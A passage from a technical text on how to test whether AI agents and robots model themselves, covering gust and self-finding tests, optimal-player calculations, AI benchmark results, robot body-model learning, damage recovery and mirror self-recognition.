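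The first term is the entropy of the final states, and the second is the entropy that remains once the option is known. Empowerment is the largest value the agent can achieve through its choice of options. With natural logarithms, raising e to this value gives the effective number of states that the agent can reliably reach. If three options are available but two lead to the same place, empowerment is ln 2, or two effective choices.

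A figure that moves independently of the agent makes the final state less predictable, but the added uncertainty is the same in both terms and cancels out. Gregor and colleagues checked that this held for their learning algorithm by adding two randomly moving distractors to a four-room maze. The agents could see the distractors but reached the same empowerment as without them.

The environment also pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. In the largest maze, agents that had to commit to a sequence of moves in advance could reliably reach about 5 states, while agents that could watch and react reached about 46. An agent that sees where it is and heads for its goal will undo a push without representing what caused it, so these corrections don't show that the agent knows something has pushed it.

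### A test procedure

A better test makes the right response depend on whether the agent caused what happened. Suppose an avatar can step left, step right or wait, and gets a point if it is on its current cell after its next move. Gusts sometimes push it by one cell, and every gust blows again on the next move.

| Agent's press | Gust | Visible movement | Prediction error | Correct next press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
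| Right | None | 1 right | 0 | Wait |
| Wait | Right | 1 right | 1 right | Left |
| Right | Left | None | 1 left | Right |
| Wait | None | None | 0 | Wait |

The first two rows look the same on the screen, and so do the last two. If all four are equally common, an agent that ignores its own presses can be right at most half the time. An agent that ignores everything that happens during its own steps, rather like the singing cricket, gets every row right except the third. An agent has to combine its press with what it sees to get all four right.

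The agent could still have memorised the four rows. Once it can also step up and down, the tester can therefore train it with sideways gusts and test it with vertical ones. The full procedure would then be:

1. Train the agent on the task, then switch off learning, as in the mark test for machines.
2. Add figures that look like the avatar or its target but move independently. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) does this at nine levels of difficulty in three environments and leaves the underlying task unchanged. Repeat with the same number of motionless figures, since a crowded picture may be hard to read for other reasons.
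3. Add a "chaser", a figure that heads wherever a trained agent would usually go. Its movement matches the presses but doesn't depend on them. Then replace some of the agent's presses with random ones, and the match will break down. An inverse model trained only on the agent's normal play could easily mistake the chaser for the avatar.
4. Add an "echo", a figure that really does copy the presses but has no bearing on the reward. The agent should be able to ignore it. A method that subtracts the average over actions will mark the echo as controlled, and it will be right.
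5. Push the avatar in some trials and another figure in others, by the same distance. Include pushes that cancel the agent's own step.
6. Count how often the agent makes a correcting press after external changes to its avatar and after matching changes that it caused. If the rates are 90 and 10 per cent, the difference of 80 points shows that it separates the two. If both are 90 per cent, it is correcting movement whatever the cause.

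The recorded-movement control described earlier, called a *yoked replay*, is also useful here, because an agent that tracks its own effects should change its behaviour soon after the recording stops matching its presses.

### Why a controllability map is not a self-model

A tester with an emulator can map everything an agent's actions affect, even if the agent presses keys at random and has learned nothing. This map describes the game, and it is evidence about the agent only if the agent has something like it and uses it.

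Even an agent that uses such a map may not know which part of it is itself. The agent can also control a box it pushes, a bullet it fires or a distant lamp. Gregor and colleagues let an agent push three blocks around a 6 × 6 grid and estimated that it could reach about 1,200 states. The agent alone can occupy at most 36 cells, so most of those states differ in where the blocks are. In the game *Asterix*, Bellemare and colleagues found that the icons showing the player's remaining lives also depended on the player's actions, which interfered with their tracking of the avatar.

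The opposite error also occurs. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a character in mid-jump doesn't respond to any input, so it briefly disappears from the map even though it is still the player's avatar.

An agent that passes the gust test knows what it causes, which is the first of the five kinds of self-knowledge. To find out whether it knows which thing it is, a tester needs a different test, with several candidates that look alike. The tester can at least separate the avatar from a box by moving the box across the room. The avatar will still respond to every press, but the box won't move until the avatar reaches it.

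## Testing whether an agent can find itself among several candidates

Moving a box across the room distinguishes the avatar from an object it pushes, but it doesn't help when every candidate is the same kind of thing, as on the board with four identical figures. There, the agent has to find the figure that moves according to its presses, and how quickly it does so is good evidence of the method it uses.

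### People and algorithms in self-finding games

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues built several simple video games to study this problem in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023). The player sees several candidates and can play well only after working out which one it is. The researchers take a minimal self to be a representation of one's body at a particular place and time, with a tag that marks this body as the agent. The picture of the board already gives the agent four bodies and their places, so the agent lacks only the tag, which resembles the special flag that Byrnes wanted to leave out of an oracle's world model.

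The 124 human players were nearly optimal, while well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train neural networks and excel at much more complex video games, were far from it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that finding oneself quickly lets people cope with new settings. In a companion paper, Paul, Ullman and colleagues (2023) call this "centering" and treat it as a step in solving any unexpected problem, since a person has to know where they stand in a situation before they can frame the problem.

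The gap is real, but it has more than one possible cause. An adult knows before the first press that a game usually provides something to steer, which a newly created network has yet to learn. A network that keeps no record of its earlier presses also can't combine the evidence from them, however long it trains. The machine scores date from 2023, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

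### What a perfect player would do

To judge whether a player is near the optimum, a tester has to calculate the optimum. Suppose the agent gets *n* free moves on the board. Walls then close around each of the four figures, leaving a gap on a different side of each one, assigned at random. The agent gets a point if its next press would move its avatar out through the gap, so the press shows which figure it takes for its own. Because the agent gets only one press, it can't score by trying to steer each figure in turn, as it could in the twenty-move version.

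As on the original board, the probability that all three impostors have dropped out is (1 − q)³, where *q* = 4^(−n) is the chance that any one of them still fits. If some are left, a perfect player guesses among the figures that still fit, and its overall chance of choosing correctly is

(1 − (1 − q)⁴) / 4q

On average, it takes 1.8 moves to single out the avatar. The table compares this perfect player with three flawed ones, in per cent.

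| Free moves | Avatar singled out | Best possible guess | Checks one figure at a time | Uses only the latest press | Always picks the leftmost starter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 42 | 68 | 44 | 68 | 25 |
| 2 | 82 | 91 | 63 | 68 | 25 |
| 3 | 95 | 98 | 81 | 68 | 25 |
| 4 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 68 | 25 |

The agent that checks one figure at a time moves on when that figure fails to match a press. It uses contingency but ignores what the other three figures are doing, so it needs about four moves to reach the accuracy a perfect player reaches in two. An agent that uses only its latest press is as accurate as a perfect player after one move but doesn't improve with more moves. With 100 episodes at each number of moves, the standard error is below 5 percentage points, small enough to tell these curves apart.

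The last column assumes that the tester has shuffled the starting positions. If the avatar always started at the left during training, an agent with the rule "I start at the left" would have scored 100 per cent with no free moves. On a fair board, no agent can score above 25 per cent before the first press, so a higher score means that something in the picture reveals which candidate is the avatar.

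The accuracy after each press is more informative than whether the early presses look like experiments. Every press is an equally good test against random impostors, so a perfect player can head somewhere useful from the start and learn which figure it is on the way.

Researchers can easily vary an agent's position in existing games. *Learning Shared Dynamics with Meta-World Models* (2018) used a mirrored version of *Pong*, in which an agent has to tell its own paddle from its opponent's by how each responds. A fixed habit such as "mine is on the right" fails when the game is mirrored, although an agent that has practised both versions could learn a habit for each.

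The same formula covers harder versions of the task. With eight figures instead of four, the chance that the agent has singled out its avatar after two moves falls from 82 to 64 per cent. If each impostor matches a press half the time instead of a quarter, the agent needs exactly twice as many moves to have the same chance of identifying its avatar.

### Agents that have done better since 2023

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, nobody tells the agent what the objects represent or how its inputs affect them, so in a game with an avatar it has to work out which object is its avatar. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

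By October, a model had overtaken people on the public games. In *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.0 completed all 25 in 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for people playing for the first time. It used a harness, which is software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. This harness also stores every picture so that the model can go back and compare them. For another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, adding the stored pictures and tools for inspecting them raised the score from 70 to 94 out of 100. *DiG-bench* (2026) had already found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could clear text versions of five of the games, and that people no longer needed fewer steps.

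These scores also depend on discovering rules and goals and on planning, so they don't isolate self-finding. The avatar may also be easy to spot. In a game logged in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the harness labelled a blue and orange square "YOU (80%)" for the agent before its first press and suggested pressing an arrow key to check. That is the right check, but on the board of identical figures no justified estimate could have started above 25 per cent.

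*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a self-finding test. It placed agents run by vision-language models in a simulated room with a mirror and one to six other bodies. Each agent had to work out which reflection followed its own actions, then go to the cube that matched its body colour. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding 71 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 67 per cent of the time. But in a separate room without a mirror, where the agents had no evidence of their own colour, Gemini still chose the right cube 38 per cent of the time and Claude 52 per cent. Some of the successes may therefore be lucky guesses or shortcuts. The bodies could also share a colour, so an agent might pick the wrong reflection and still reach the right cube.

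Unlike all these models, a domain-restricted agent hasn't learned about games and mirrors from human text and pictures. Some methods let such an agent learn during training which signals it controls. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) compares 80 runs of patterned actions with 80 runs of random ones and keeps the signals that behave differently between the two. Agents trained on those signals matched agents that had been given the correct list in 11 of 12 settings, with up to 100 distractors. *AD3* (2024) handles distractors that look just like the agent by inferring the hidden actions that move them. Both methods solve a different problem from the board's, where the avatar changes every episode and the agent has to find it in two or three moves. The comparison by Liu and colleagues takes about 32,000 steps and produces one fixed list.

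An agent can acquire that ability through *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains it on many related tasks until it can work out within an episode which task it faces. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) concluded that the changing activity of such an agent's network acts as a belief state, a running estimate of facts the agent can't observe. On the board, this would be the probability that each of the four figures is the avatar. The agent needs memory to build up this estimate. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a baseline agent that received its last action and reward but remembered nothing earlier. It learned to avoid one option that was always bad, but chose more or less at random among the rest and earned about zero reward. A fair test of deep reinforcement learning on self-finding therefore has to include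 an agent with memory, trained on episodes in which the avatar keeps changing.

### A robot that learns its own delay

On the board, the avatar moves as soon as the agent presses a key. A robot's arm takes time to start, and the length of that delay can help to identify it. Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, used this with an arm that carried six coloured markers:

1. The arm made 500 random movements in front of a camera, which took about 45 minutes.
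2. Whenever a marker started to move, the program recorded the time since the latest command.
3. The program sorted these times into bins of 1/30 of a second, dropped every bin with less than half the count of the fullest one, and averaged the rest.

In two recordings of the arm alone, the estimates were 1.03 and 1.04 seconds. Stoytchev then edited a second arm into the video, moving independently of the first. Its movements were spread almost evenly over the bins and did not shift the peak, so the estimate was again 1.03 seconds.

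With the delay known, the program could sort markers into "self" and "other". It counted a movement as contingent if it began within 25 per cent of the expected delay, or between 0.78 and 1.29 seconds after a command. For each marker, let *C* be the number of commands, *M* the number of times the marker started to move and *T* the number of those starts that were contingent. The program calculated

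N = T/C and S = T/M

and classified a marker as "self" if both were above 0.75. A marker that hardly ever follows a command has a low N. One that follows every command but also moves at many other times has a low S. (The formulas call N the necessity index and S the sufficiency index, but the overview earlier in the paper defines the two names the other way round.)

This rule at first rejected the robot's own shoulder, because the shoulder markers moved for only four of the seven possible combinations of joints, which limited N to about 0.57. Stoytchev fixed this by calculating N separately for each combination and requiring a high value for at least one. All six of the robot's markers then scored above 0.9 on both measures, and none of the other arm's markers scored above 0.23.

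The program had more trouble when the second arm repeated every movement of the first 0.66 seconds later. The delays then formed two peaks, at about 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, and the program averaged across them to get 1.36 seconds, which is wrong for both arms. But if it had learned its delay beforehand, it classified every marker correctly, because the copy always moved too late. By the same arithmetic, a copy that lagged by less than about a quarter of a second would fall inside the window and be classified as "self".

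Stoytchev also showed the robot its own arm live on a television. Once the program ignored periods when a marker was out of view, it recognised five of the six markers on the screen. It missed the yellow one, which looked too much like the wall behind it. In these experiments the robot only sorted the markers. The result would become a self-model in the sense used here if the robot used it to act, for instance to guide its hand to an object it could see only on the screen.

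### Live, late and recorded movement

Stoytchev took the two-arm design from research on infants. In experiments like those Lorraine Bahrick and John Watson published in 1985, an infant faces two screens. One shows the infant's own legs live, and the other shows a recording of another infant's legs, which serves as a yoked replay. In a later version that Stoytchev describes, Flom and Bahrick put glowing dots on the infants' socks and showed only the dots. Five-month-olds still distinguished their own live movement from the recording, so they didn't need to recognise their legs by shape or texture.

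Delayed video can test two abilities, depending on the length of the delay. With a delay of a second or so, the movement on the screen still depends on what the viewer has just done, and a viewer who allows for the delay can find the match. With a delay of a few minutes, the viewer can no longer use this match. The three-year-olds who missed the sticker in Rochat's delayed-video example therefore needed another way to connect the image with themselves, and their failure doesn't show that they were poor at detecting contingency.

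A short unknown delay should only slightly increase the number of comparisons a game-playing agent needs to find its avatar. Suppose the avatar may respond to each press at once or one, two or three moves late. With four figures and four possible delays, the agent must choose among 16 combinations, of which 15 are wrong. If it varies its presses at random, each wrong combination still fits the evidence after *n* comparisons with probability 4^(−n). After three comparisons, an average of 15/64 or 0.23 wrong combinations remain, compared with 3/64 or 0.05 when the agent knows the delay. A fourth comparison reduces the average to 0.06. So a good agent needs roughly one extra comparison, plus the time it spends waiting for the response. If it takes much longer, it may be treating late responses as noise.

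### A protocol with four conditions

The walled version of the board can combine these controls. In every condition the figures look identical, the tester shuffles their starting cells, and the agent gets three free moves before the walls close.

- *Live:* the avatar obeys each press at once, and the three impostors move at random.
- *Delayed:* the avatar obeys each press one move late.
- *Yoked replay:* no figure obeys the agent. One repeats the avatar's movements from an earlier episode, and the others move at random.
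- *Switched:* after the agent has had time to find its avatar, control passes to another figure without any visible sign. The agent gets three more moves, and then the walls close.

The table gives the expected results for four ways of finding the avatar, including a shortcut missing from the earlier table. An agent often presses the same key several times in a row, so its avatar tends to move in straight lines while random impostors zigzag. Another player watching the screen could therefore pick out the avatar without knowing any of the agent's key presses.

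| How the agent chooses | Live | Delayed | Yoked replay | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares several presses with the movements | About 98% correct | About 25% if it expects an immediate response; much higher if it has learned to allow for delays | No consistent choice | Moves to the new avatar, if it has learned that control can change |
| Compares only the latest press | 68% | About 25% | No consistent choice | 68% after a single press |
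| Follows the figure that moves in straight lines | Well above 25% | As in live | Picks the replayed figure | Moves to the new avatar |
| Picks the leftmost starter | 25% | 25% | Picks the leftmost starter | Stays with the leftmost starter |

The agent that looks for straight lines does well in three of the four conditions and fails only in the replay. Results from the switch can also mislead. An agent that remembers only its latest press adjusts after one move, whereas an agent that rules out every figure that has ever failed to match will already have ruled out its new avatar. Quick recovery is therefore good evidence only if the agent also improves with more presses in the live condition. Even an ideal agent told about the switch would need the usual two or three moves to find its new avatar. Without a warning it would need longer, because the old avatar still matches a press by luck one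 time in four.

The delayed column applies only if the agent varies its presses. If it presses "left" three times, its avatar goes left whether or not there is a delay. The tester should check how varied the presses were before interpreting the result.

Several faults can spoil the experiment without showing up in the scores:

- The program may always draw the avatar last, so that it appears on top when two figures overlap, or may always store it first in the list that the agent receives. Running the test with no free moves will catch this, since accuracy should then be 25 per cent.
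- A replay can turn out to be live. If the tester restarts a deterministic agent from the same saved copy on the same board, it will press the same keys as in the recording, and the replayed figure will appear to obey. The recording should come from a different episode, and its movements should match the agent's present presses only about a quarter of the time.
- The agent may not receive its own presses as an input, and not every network passes them on internally. Such an agent lacks half of the evidence and can fail however well it could compare the two.
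- Training may never have included delays or switches. A failure then shows that the agent's method doesn't extend to them, which is worth knowing, but it isn't evidence that the agent can't find its avatar in the live condition.

Finally, the tester should train the agent to use a ring drawn round its avatar, then run some episodes with the ring shown. An agent that still presses towards the wrong gap has trouble with the walls or the keys, so the tester can't use its other scores to judge whether it can find itself.

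## Checking whether a robot has learned a model of its own body

A game-playing agent that has found its figure on the board has nothing more to learn about its body, because every figure fills a single cell. A robot's body has lengths, joints and weights, and any of them can change. A robot can pick out its own arm on a television and still not know how far that arm will reach. Many robots have learned such facts about their bodies from their own movements, but in nearly all of them engineers built a separate part to store what the robot learned. It is harder to test a controller that may have learned about its body while learning to do something else.

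### Motor babbling and a two-joint arm

Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani report in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Visually Guided Movement* that newborns spend up to a fifth of their waking time touching their own faces. Roboticists have borrowed the idea and call it *motor babbling*. A robot issues random commands and records the sensor readings that follow each one. It then fits a forward model to these records and uses the model to plan, searching for commands predicted to produce the intended result.

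Olsson and colleagues used a robot dog that started with no information about what its sensors measured or what its motors did. It worked out roughly how its camera's pixels were arranged by calculating, from 500 frames, how much information each pixel's readings gave about the others'. It then tried each setting of its two neck motors 15 times and averaged the effect on the picture. To follow a moving ball, it looked up the neck movement whose average effect corresponded to the ball's motion.

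A simple arm shows how little data a body model can need. Suppose the arm moves in a plane, with an upper arm of length L₁ and a forearm of length L₂. If θ₁ is the angle of the upper arm above the horizontal and θ₂ is the bend at the elbow, the position of the hand relative to the shoulder is

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The robot can read both joint angles and see its hand, but it doesn't know the lengths of its upper arm (L₁) and forearm (L₂). When it holds the arm straight out, with both angles at zero, the hand is at (50, 0) in centimetres, which shows only that the lengths add up to 50. When it bends the elbow to 90 degrees, the hand is at (30, 20), so L₁ is 30 and L₂ is 20. It can now predict that its hand should be at (20, 30) in a pose it has never tried, with the upper arm pointing straight up and the forearm horizontal.

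Real measurements contain errors, so the robot should fit the lengths to many poses. Poses with a nearly straight elbow give less accurate estimates, because solving for the lengths means dividing by sin θ₂. An error of 1 cm in the hand's position can shift an estimated length by 1 cm when the elbow is at a right angle, but by almost 6 cm when the elbow bends only 10 degrees. If the robot also has to learn where its shoulder is and which way each joint points when its sensor reads zero, there are six unknowns. Each pose gives two numbers, so the robot needs at least three poses.

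Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, did the same calculation for a simulated arm with seven joints. The arm had 34 unknowns, and each pose gave six numbers for the hand's position and orientation, so at least six poses were needed. In their tests, four poses gave unstable answers, while eight brought the error below a millimetre.

### Robots that learned their own shape

A robot can also collect such data by setting itself goals instead of moving at random. *Know Your Body Through Intrinsic Goals* (2018) proposes that infants don't babble at random either. Its simulated robot, which had two arms and 30 touch sensors, set itself goals of touching particular places on its body and favoured those at which it was still improving. Its goals eventually covered the whole body.

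In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson used a robot's movements to distinguish between possible models of its body. The four-legged robot had eight motorised joints and could sense the angle of each joint and the tilt of its body. After each movement, a program built 15 candidate models of how the robot's parts might fit together. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, and the robot carried it out. After 16 movements, this method had found the right arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random. With so few runs, chance could explain much of that difference.

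The damage test gave a clearer result. The researchers removed the lower part of one leg, and the robot estimated the length of the remaining part with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions. It then used the revised model to plan a new gait and moved forward again. The program made this easier by keeping the arrangement of parts it had found before the damage and changing only their sizes. The robot also built its models in a simulator that already contained the laws of physics, as Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the origins of self-modeling*.

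Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson built a robot's self-model without a simulator in 2019. Their four-jointed arm made about 1,000 random movements, and a neural network learned to predict the results. Evarts (2019), in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*, reports that after less than 35 hours of training the model matched the arm to within about 4 cm. The arm then picked up objects and dropped them into a container. It always succeeded when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44 per cent of the time when it had to rely on the model for the whole task. The lower figure is the better measure of the model, because corrections can hide its errors.

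To keep its elbow from hitting a shelf, a robot must predict where its whole arm will be, not just its hand. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore trained a network to calculate how far any point in space is from the surface of the robot's body, for any joint angles. They used 7,888 random poses of a real arm, recorded by five depth cameras, and the model was accurate to about one per cent of the workspace. In simulation, the robot had to touch a sphere behind an obstacle. A planner using the model found paths for 95 of 100 layouts, and 92 of those paths worked.

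Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) reports that learning took about three hours. But Chen and colleagues needed about 8 seconds to record each real pose, so recording 7,888 poses would have taken about 17.5 hours.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, trained a network to predict a robot arm's outline from its joint angles, using only one ordinary camera and 12,000 small pictures. Its predictions were closer to the arm's actual outline than the stored picture with the most similar joint angles, so it hadn't simply memorised its training data. The method depended on clean outlines filmed against a white background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tested it with clutter and noise and added steps to clean up the pictures first.

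Other researchers have done without joint sensors. *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that takes one picture of a robot and predicts how each point on it will move after a small change in the commands. For training, twelve cameras filmed the robot carrying out random commands for two to three hours, but afterwards the controller needed only one camera. The method worked on a soft air-driven hand, a flexible wrist-like platform, a cheap arm with loose joints and a rigid hand with 16 joints. It controlled each joint of the rigid hand to within 3 degrees.

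All these robots learned from pictures that showed only their own body. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, filmed a humanoid with 29 joints next to a person or an identical robot. The humanoid's joint readings should match one of the bodies in a picture taken at the same moment, but probably none in a picture taken at another moment. A network trained on this difference chose the right body more than 99.5 per cent of the time, although the pictures came from a fixed outside camera and the task didn't require recognising a reflection.

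The researchers then used the chosen outlines to train a model of the body's shape. The model overlapped with the real body by 90 per cent, the same as a model trained on perfect labels. When they made half the labels wrong, the overlap fell to 11 per cent. The robot used its model to bring its hand within 10 cm of a lamp in 44 of 50 trials. When the lamp was behind a board with a hole in it, the robot succeeded in 10 of 14 trials.

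### Models that engineers built and models that nobody built

In all these systems, engineers decided that the robot would have a body model, gave the model its own program or network, and wrote the software that uses it. A tester already knows that the model exists and only has to check its accuracy, which can still be difficult. Chen and Tan compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. The models produced about equally good pictures, but their average errors in predicting the hand's position were 2.5 and 34 mm. The planning software didn't reveal the problem either. With both models, it found commands that should have put the hand within about 0.03 mm of its target, but the actual misses averaged 2.3 and 7.6 mm. The tester therefore has to measure where the hand ends up.

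A built-in model can be hard to interpret. *Body schema or the body as its own best model* (2022) calls a model *explicit* if it is clear which part of it corresponds to which part of the body, as when one number stands for the length of the left forearm. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) compares body models and places conventional robots near the explicit end of the range and the octopus near the other end. The network of Hu and colleagues has no number for the forearm, but its engineers know where the model is and can query it about any pose.

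An ordinary controller poses a different problem, because it is a network trained only to turn sensor readings into useful commands. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one by reinforcement learning on many randomly generated legged and wheeled robots. They gave it no description of the body, but its memory could cover many seconds and include earlier falls. On ten simulated robots it had never controlled, it averaged 0.96 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, compared with 0.78 for a controller that had a short memory but received a description of each body. On real robots, it also coped with a locked knee and with stilts.

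This controller may have learned to represent its body, or it may have learned many ways of walking and when to switch between them. Its activations for four humanoid bodies looked alike at first but formed separate clusters within five seconds. Liu and colleagues interpret these clusters as stable internal models of each body. But different bodies also produce different sensor readings, so a simple running record of those readings could form clusters too. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) reports a stable body-related subnetwork that could raise similar doubts. These doubts are a reason to find out first how much behaviour can reveal.

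### Damage without warning

The usual test is to change a limb without updating the controller, then measure how wrong its predictions become and how long it takes to recover. In the five-camera study, Chen and colleagues unplugged a motor so that one joint stayed at 90 degrees, and the gap between the predicted and observed shapes grew sharply. The program then searched for the joint angles that best explained the observed shape. The inferred angle for that joint was always about 90 degrees, whatever the commands, which showed that the motor had failed. When the researchers instead attached a plastic stick to the hand, the inferred angles matched the commands, which showed that the body's shape had changed.

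After 50 new poses and about eight minutes of training, the model was accurate again. Recording the poses would add nearly seven minutes at the earlier rate of 8 seconds each. Training time also depends on the computer, so a tester should report how much new data the robot needed. Hu and colleagues measured this by replacing part of their robot arm with a bent piece and retraining the model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 new pictures.

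An ordinary controller usually makes no predictions that a tester can read, so the tester can only observe how the robot recovers from damage. Recovery is weak evidence of a self-model, because a robot can recover quickly without revising a model of its body. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 gaits and their expected speeds, calculated in a simulation of the undamaged robot. When the robot slowed down, it tried a promising gait, measured the result and revised its estimates for similar gaits. With four kinds of damage, it typically found a good gait in about a minute, after eight trials. With one leg missing, it walked at 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard gait.

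The map is a self-model in the sense used here, since it represents the robot's abilities and guides its actions. But it represents only which gaits have stopped working, not the missing leg, so the method is a good comparison for a controller that supposedly represents its body's shape.

Kano, Sato and colleagues (2017), in *A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage*, built a five-armed robot that needs no such map. Each arm makes small random movements and pushes harder when the ground's resistance helps the robot move in the desired direction. When the researchers broke arms during a walk, the remaining arms reorganised within a few seconds. Each arm's rule depends on the arm's position on the body, but no rule or stored number changes when an arm breaks. The coordination comes from the forces between the arms and the ground. The arms moved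 at random when the researchers held the robot up so that they touched nothing.

*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) calls these two approaches self-modelling and control-adaptation. According to the paper, self-modelling needs more data but can handle very large changes, whereas control-adaptation often works only if the damaged robot still behaves much like the simulated one. A tester should therefore include both mild and severe damage, and should give the comparison controller the same amount of new data.

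### Recovery in one task, testing in another

A tester can find out whether a controller has learned about its changed body by letting it recover in one task and then testing it in another. Suppose the tester cuts 5 cm off the forearm of the two-joint arm. The controller then practises reaching for a target at (30, 20), where the forearm points straight up, and at first its hand stops 5 cm too low. It can correct this error for this target either by learning that its forearm is now 15 cm long or by just learning to aim 5 cm higher.

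The tester then hides the hand from the camera and puts the target at (20, 30), where the forearm has to point roughly sideways. A controller that has learned the new length can reach it on the first attempt. One that still aims 5 cm higher will miss by about 6 cm, and one that has learned nothing since the damage will miss by 5 cm.

Hiding the hand is essential, because feedback can correct for a change that the controller hasn't learned. Li and colleagues attached 350 grams of weights to their flexible platform, and it still came within 7.3 mm of its target without retraining. A camera tracked the platform's distance from the target throughout, so the controller could correct its errors without learning anything about the weights.

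The size of the change also matters. A controller trained on forearms of 10 and 20 cm may have learned two sets of habits and how to tell which set to use. This would be a self-model that covers only two bodies. Testing the controller with a 15 cm forearm would show whether it can handle a length between them. As with the sham marks in the mirror test, the tester should also include trials in which someone handles the arm the same way without changing its length.

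New tasks can help test for a self-model even when the robot is undamaged. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a model on a simulated four-legged robot's random movements, then used only that model to train a walking policy. They used the same model to train a jumping policy without collecting more data, but they had to supply a new reward. Across six simulated robots, the advantage over learning directly from the same amount of data grew with the number of joints. They report a 3,000 per cent improvement on a real robot with 12 joints, but that figure is hard to interpret because the directly trained robot never walked forward.

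The table shows which results a tester could get from a controller with only feedback and fixed reflexes.

| Result | Would an adaptive reflex also produce it? |
|---|---|
| The robot moves again soon after losing a limb | Yes, as in the brittle-star robot |
| It coordinates its remaining limbs in a new way | Yes, if forces from the ground can reorganise them |
| It reaches its target despite an unexpected load | Yes, if it can sense its error as it moves |
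| It recovers faster when the same damage happens again | No, but trial and error with a memory could |
| Its prediction error rises after damage | No, but a fault alarm that affects nothing else could |
| It works out which joint has failed and plans around it | No |
| It allows for the change on its first attempt at another task, without feedback | No |

Liu and colleagues tested their controller only on locomotion, so their results don't show whether it could use what it learned about a body in another task. To find out, a tester could also train the controller to press a switch with one foot, without using stilts in training. The tester would then fit the stilts, let the robot walk for a few seconds and have it press the switch without seeing its foot. If it has learned how long its legs now are, it should stop the foot at the right height on the first try. The tester would then clear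 its memory and have it press the switch again before it takes a step. If it does just as well, it didn't need anything it had learned by walking.

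## Putting a robot in front of a mirror

Engineers who build a robot that recognises itself in a mirror can list which parts of the skill it learned and which parts they programmed, but nobody can do this for a chimpanzee or a fish. Robots are therefore a good way to find out how little a system needs to pass the mirror test. Most of these robots need only a version of kinesthetic-visual matching, the pairing of felt and seen movement.

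### Three explanations for a moving shape

Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, describe Nico, a humanoid upper body with the proportions of a one-year-old. For each moving shape in the camera's picture, Nico's program weighs three explanations:

- *Inanimate:* the shape seems to move only now and then, with the same small probability in every frame.
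- *Self:* the shape moves with one probability while Nico's motors are running and with another while they are still.
- *Another agent:* the shape follows the same two probabilities as "self", but its motors are hidden, so the program has to estimate whether they are running.

After each frame, the program multiplies the probability of each explanation by the probability of that frame under that explanation. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

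Nico learned three probabilities of motion by watching its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. Each started at 0.5. By the end, the estimates were that an inanimate shape would move in 2 per cent of frames, and that Nico's own arm would move in 73 per cent of frames when its motors were running and 11 per cent when they were idle.

Suppose Nico's motors run for two frames and stop in the third, and a shape in the mirror does the same. The program starts with a probability of 0.8 that the shape is inanimate, 0.1 that it is Nico and 0.1 that it is another agent. To model another agent, it also needs the chances per frame that a moving agent will stop and that a still one will start. Values of 0.1 for stopping and 0.03 for starting would roughly suit Nico, which moved its arm for about one second in every five.

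| Frame | Motors and shape | Probability if self | If another agent | If inanimate | Self / other / inanimate afterwards, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 10 / 10 / 80 |
| 1 | Both moving | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 56 / 32 / 12 |
| 2 | Both moving | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 68 / 32 / 0.4 |
| 3 | Both still | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 84 / 16 / 0.6 |

The first two frames nearly rule out an inanimate object. The third best distinguishes Nico from another agent. By then the program gives a moving agent an 87 per cent chance of continuing to move, so it would be a coincidence if another agent stopped exactly when Nico's motors did.

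Gold and Scassellati ran the experiment 20 times, and Nico learned from scratch each time. In every run, Nico classified its reflection as "self" after one complete arm movement. It classified the experimenter as another agent, whether he was juggling or hardly moving.

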